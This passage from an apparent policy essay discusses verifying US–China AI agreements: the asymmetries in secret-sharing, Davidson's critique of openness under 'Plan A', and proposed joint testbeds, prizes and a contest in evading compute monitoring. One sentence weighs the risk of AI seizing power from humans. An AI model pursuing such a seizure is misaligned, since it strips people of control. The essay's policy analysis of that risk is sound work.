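Beijing could also use foreign secrets more easily than Washington could, by passing them to whichever Chinese company needed them. If American inspectors learned a valuable Chinese method, their government would have to decide whether to tell OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or all of them, and any company it left out would complain. So the same access could be worth more to China even if the two countries had equally good secrets.

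The US government could make monitoring easier for its companies to accept by applying the same disclosure rules to all of them, so that cooperating wouldn't put any company at a disadvantage to an American competitor. It could also pay for the equipment and staff time. Neither measure would compensate companies for a stolen training method, so they would presumably still push for notices that contain as little as possible.

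### Whether openness would strengthen China

Tom Davidson of Forethought raises the most serious version of the American worry in his criticism of Plan A, under which countries would publish their AI research. China is now well behind in compute and in discovering new methods. Davidson thinks Plan A would nearly close the compute gap and entirely close the methods gap. If the agreement then collapsed into a race, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today.

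Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) would only partly restore the American advantage. China would lose most of its added compute, but it would keep the published methods and probably the latest chip technology, which it could combine with its greater industrial capacity. Davidson considers it very plausible that China would end up dominant, and he fears this would put a single dictator in charge of the world.

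He thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of AI seizing power from humans by much more than it would increase the danger of Chinese domination. He remains broadly sympathetic to the plan but would like versions that preserve more of the present balance. His judgment depends on the slowdown, which gives researchers time to make AI safe. An agreement that shared research without slowing AI development would strengthen China and do much less to reduce the danger from AI.

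Monitoring without a veto therefore requires sharing less information. The United States could warn China by disclosing when a model will launch and how well it hacks, without revealing how to build it. China could still use the information to set a target for its researchers, but this risk is much smaller than that of opening American laboratories, and smaller still if Chinese companies would have reached the same abilities within months anyway.

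### What the two countries could start now

Governments can begin testing equipment before settling any of this. In War on the Rocks, Daley recommends joint technical testing before either side has hardened its negotiating position. He cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he suggests short cycles of work that could start as separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. Engineers would find out what each device can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it leaks.

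Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment as another model. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to compare methods of checking a limit on the size of tests. The two governments had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974 but had never ratified it, largely because they disagreed about verification. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

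IFP has the most detailed list of first steps for the United States. It reports that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US agency for testing AI, to lead a consortium with industry that would do the following:

- **Build shared testbeds.** A rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million and a good cluster for prototypes tens of millions, so companies would donate hardware for researchers to experiment on and break.
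- **Offer prizes.** Small ones would reward solutions to narrow problems, such as working out from power readings what a data centre is doing when its owner is trying to disguise it.
- **Run a contest in cheating.** Teams with their own small clusters would sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run models but not train them. They would win money for breaking the agreement undetected, or for proving that another team had broken it.
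- **Build a pilot data centre.** It would show whether the separate devices work together at an acceptable cost, while US intelligence agencies looked for ways to fool them.

The contest is the most useful of these ideas because it would expose each device to attacks its designers hadn't thought of. IFP admits that no contest could match the effort a major state would make to evade a real treaty.

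A programme led by the US government could also make China less willing to trust the results. IFP acknowledges this but thinks speed matters more at the start than foreign participation. That may be right for basic research, but waiting to involve China until the designs were finished would be a mistake, because Chinese engineers would then have to accept or reject American equipment they had no part in designing.

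IFP would also use the new US–China dialogue to discuss which verification tools each country might accept, and whether the two sides or a third party should do the checking. It suggests working on common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. Chinese and American companies have signed the same promises before, at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. If official talks stall, unofficial ones could continue. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of discussion on AI and security since 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues.

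A first joint test wouldn't need either country's best model or newest chips. The United States has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Amodo is already building its pilot on a rack of H200s. Each country's engineers could run an openly available model on the same kind of chip, let the other side's devices monitor it, and try to cheat.
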